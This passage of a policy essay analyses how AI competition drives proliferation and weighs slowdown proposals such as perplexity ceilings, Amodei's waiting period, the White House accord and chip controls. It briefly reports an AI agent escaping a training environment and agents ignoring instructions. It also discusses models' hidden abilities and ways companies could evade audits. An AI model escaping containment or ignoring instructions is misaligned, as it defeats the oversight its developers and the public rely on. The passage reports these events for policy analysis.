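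GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before any customer did. But OpenAI had tightened those tests after the summer's public failure. Customers soon notice when an agent ignores instructions, but they can't tell whether a developer has properly tested how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Competition for customers probably rewards reliability more than precautions against rare disasters.

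### How far competition explains the conduct

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists racing, accidents and corporate indifference among the things that make AI more dangerous. Asking what each company would have done as the only developer helps separate the effect of racing from those of the other factors.

Without rivals, OpenAI would have had no use for a rule about them. Anthropic would have found its thresholds just as vague, but it could have kept its promise to pause without losing ground. According to Firstpost, Anthropic's statement on the change cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Competition was therefore probably a necessary part of that decision, but not the only one. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the role of competition, though, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient.

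The shorter tests are harder to attribute to competition, because a sole developer would also want to save money, release products and automate slow work. But it would have less reason to release a new version every few weeks, so competition probably contributed. Nobody has published the figures needed to say how much. Outsiders could compare periods of stronger and weaker competition if they had a record of when each model's training ended, when testers got access and what the testers found.

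Changed beliefs about danger can outweigh competition, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company slowed down while Chinese developers were catching up and prices were falling, and it later said it had done so despite competitive losses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" because AI was advancing so quickly.

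But Anthropic, like OpenAI, had held models back, and when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman agreed publicly. Each company may have found it easier to hold back because the other was doing so, much as the volunteers tended to match their rival's last move. Both companies were also reacting to the same alarming incidents, so their restraint doesn't show that either would follow the other in calmer times.

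## Would easing the competition slow the spread?

If racing makes capable models spread faster, easing the race should slow the spread. In the second half of 2026, companies and governments proposed or adopted several measures that might ease the race. Most are too recent or too vague to have had measurable results. Their effect on proliferation depends mainly on whom they would slow, which can be worked out for each measure.

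### Slowing leaders, followers or both

Suppose closed leaders and open-weight followers both make one month of progress each month, measured at today's pace. The followers are four months behind, which was Epoch AI's average for early 2026. The table shows what happens if a measure halves the speed of one or both groups for a year, assuming that followers learn nothing from leaders.

| Who slows to half speed | Leaders' progress in a year | When open-weight models reach today's frontier | Gap after a year |
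|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months' worth | Month 4 | 4 months' worth |
| Leaders only | 6 months' worth | Month 4 | None (followers draw level in month 8) |
| Followers only | 12 months' worth | Month 8 | 10 months' worth |
| Both | 6 months' worth | Month 8 | 4 months' worth |

Slowing only the leaders does not delay the day when anyone can download today's best capabilities. It also gives the leaders new rivals by month 8, which could restart the race. Slowing only the followers delays the spread by four months, but the leaders keep racing one another, with less competition from free models.

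Real followers learn from leaders. If they could only copy what leaders had four months earlier, halving the leaders' speed would halve the progress followers made beyond today's frontier by the end of the year, from eight months' worth at the current pace to four. Real followers probably fall somewhere between copying and working independently, since Kimi K3 seems to have been mainly Moonshot's own work, with some help from Claude's outputs.

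### A ceiling based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The usual form is

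log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Lower values are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Despite this seemingly small gain, OpenAI says its models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems consistently at around 0.76.

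On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

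Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December. He published its pretraining figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The OpenAI models below show the problem. The ability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports both sets of figures.

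| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that companies would make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models, and would put more effort into reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents. A shift toward reinforcement learning might also help followers, because leaders would buy more training environments, which suppliers could later resell at a discount.

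The AI Futures Project supports a perplexity limit despite its faults. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Other developers could steal those methods or learn them through leaks, and speed up. A company that later broke the agreement could also jump ahead quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

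At first, a ceiling near today's frontier would slow only the leaders. Followers would keep advancing until they reached it, leaving more developers with models of about equal ability. What happened next would depend on whether the followers had agreed to the limit. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Open-weight developers might find it especially hard to meet the conditions for going further, because nobody can monitor every private copy of a published model.

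### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei prefers to slow the use of AI to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, asks for a US law that would apply only to frontier companies. Companies could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, although Amodei does not specify the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

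Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US leaders are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12–23% of such a lead, and almost half of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in early December. But Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, so the company should lose less than six weeks of progress.

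Amodei also wants stricter limits on China's access to chips, including chips in foreign data centres. His full plan would therefore slow American leaders by law, and Chinese followers only as far as the chip controls worked. Anthropic is also trying to limit proliferation directly by training its sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

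### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
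2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method for testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

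None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or whether it may publish weights. Controls use computing power, so they may slow the signatories a little. In Gan's race model, devoting more to safety made a race less dangerous without slowing it, and the accord could work the same way. But laboratories in the model that put 25% of their compute into safety still faced a 54% chance of catastrophe if they raced, compared with 4% at the best common pace.

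The accord has not visibly slowed the spread of frontier capabilities. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open sixteen days after signing, as it had promised in August. The regular meetings could still lead to an agreement on speed. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity limits as part of the companies' work on standards.

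### Testing before release

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). By August the White House was planning to vet such models before companies released them widely. Siegler reported that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry, and that other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

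Common tests can remove a reason to cut corners. In Gan's model, a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival for the commercial prize are

odds = e^(0.075 × months of head start)

If only one laboratory spends two extra months on testing, its odds fall by 14%. If its rival must do the same, the head start and the odds don't change. But the laboratory that finishes training first can still start testing first, so both still have a reason to develop quickly.

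Testing models before release slows public access more than it slows development, because a company can use its new model internally while it waits. It also delays followers that want to distil the model. But the American scheme is voluntary and no Chinese company signed the accord, so it cannot delay releases by the Chinese developers that publish most of the strongest open weights. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 in July, but they had no power to delay its release.

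Vetting can even increase proliferation if it makes access to American models unreliable. The Hindustan Times reported in July that the US government's unpredictable approach to access was encouraging customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Its main example was the three-week interruption to Fable.

That explanation is plausible, but price is a strong alternative. DeepSeek's most capable model cost an average of $0.04 per task in one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Fable. Z.ai also launched GLM-5.2 in June, when use of Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled. Nobody has separated the effect of the interruption from the effects of cheaper and better models. A short, predictable test would probably drive away fewer customers than a sudden withdrawal.

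### Restricting chips and punishing distillation

The US has aimed other measures directly at followers. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips outside China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

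A longer wait between releases also raises the average lag, which equals the lag at release plus half the time between releases. For a developer whose models come out two months behind, going from six months between releases to twelve raises the average lag from five months to eight. The lag of the whole open-weight field would rise this much only if Moonshot were its sole leader. Developers such as Meta and Amazon could fill some of the gap, and Moonshot may keep some of its access. The rule is also too new for its effect to show in any release.

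Earlier chip restrictions had a side effect that favours proliferation. The Hindustan Times reports that the restrictions are part of the reason Chinese developers have focused on models that run efficiently. These developers have made heavy use of designs that activate only the relevant part of a model for each request. These models are cheaper for everyone to run, so a policy that makes training harder for a trailing developer can make its finished models more useful to others.

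The US has also threatened sanctions over distillation, and some officials reportedly wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models. If distillation mostly saves time on particular skills, stopping it would slow followers only modestly. A blacklist could slow a developer much more, but mainly by cutting it off from suppliers and customers rather than by stopping distillation.

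China could limit the spread more directly by restricting foreign downloads of Chinese models, as it was reportedly considering. This would reduce the number of new actors outside China that obtain frontier capabilities, without slowing Chinese research. It would also remove some of the lowest-priced competition facing the leading American developers.

### The dilemma of one-sided restraint

The slowdown at the frontier in mid-2026 is a rough test of restraint by leaders. OpenAI paused in August, then again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and Anthropic had also held models back. Over roughly the same period, Moonshot's lag at release fell by about a month between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, as one would expect if leaders slowed and followers did not. But two models are very little evidence, and the leaders also released several strong models during those months.

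A leader that fears being overtaken has a reason to demand limits on followers before it slows down. But those limits can make a foreign government more determined to build an independent industry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind may respond with a dangerous gamble on a system it doesn't understand.

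Holding followers back could also strengthen the leaders' position in their domestic market. R1 was probably one reason OpenAI published gpt-oss, and low-cost open-weight models give customers an alternative when a leader raises its prices or withdraws a model. With weaker followers, leaders would have less reason to lower prices or publish weights. They might also feel able to spend longer on testing, unless they were just as worried about one another.

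### Whether leaders can agree and keep to it

The best argument for coordination is that a company that holds back alone hurts itself a lot and achieves little. In Gan's model, a laboratory that adopts the slow common pace alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together. OpenAI makes a similar argument from experience, saying its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In July, senior employees at several leading laboratories had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

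An agreement could also reduce the pressure the companies put on each other. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages other companies to copy its speed as well as its precautions. If so, a leading company can't easily influence the race without speeding it up.

Verification is a serious obstacle because a company gains most from a secret advance while its competitors are waiting. Companies could alter a perplexity figure by changing the scoring method or the text used to measure it, and Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data to catch them. Auditors might also have to train the model a little further to reveal abilities that its developer had hidden.

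Anthropic's postponed training run shows how little outsiders can see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's at every frontier company. That could work for American companies, but it would leave Chinese developers unchecked unless their government agreed to something similar.

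Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

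Publicly agreeing with an essay may fall well short of making an illegal deal, but no court has decided the question. Gan notes that US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Safety standards are easier to defend under that rule than agreements about prices or output. A limit on how capable a product may be is harder to classify, because it is a safety measure that also restricts what customers can buy.

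Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety. A law that set the limits itself would do more, since the companies would no longer have to agree among themselves and inspectors could have legal powers. Critics object that the largest companies would help to write such a law and use it to keep others out. Amodei's plan partly answers this by exempting smaller developers, but the exemption also leaves them free to catch up. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a similar exemption alongside a collective limit on yearly progress at the frontier.

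American law alone cannot close that gap, because many of the strongest followers are in China. In his first essay, Amodei proposed that the US coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China's government would have to accept limits on its developers while the US continued to restrict the hardware they need, and it might demand an end to the export controls in return.
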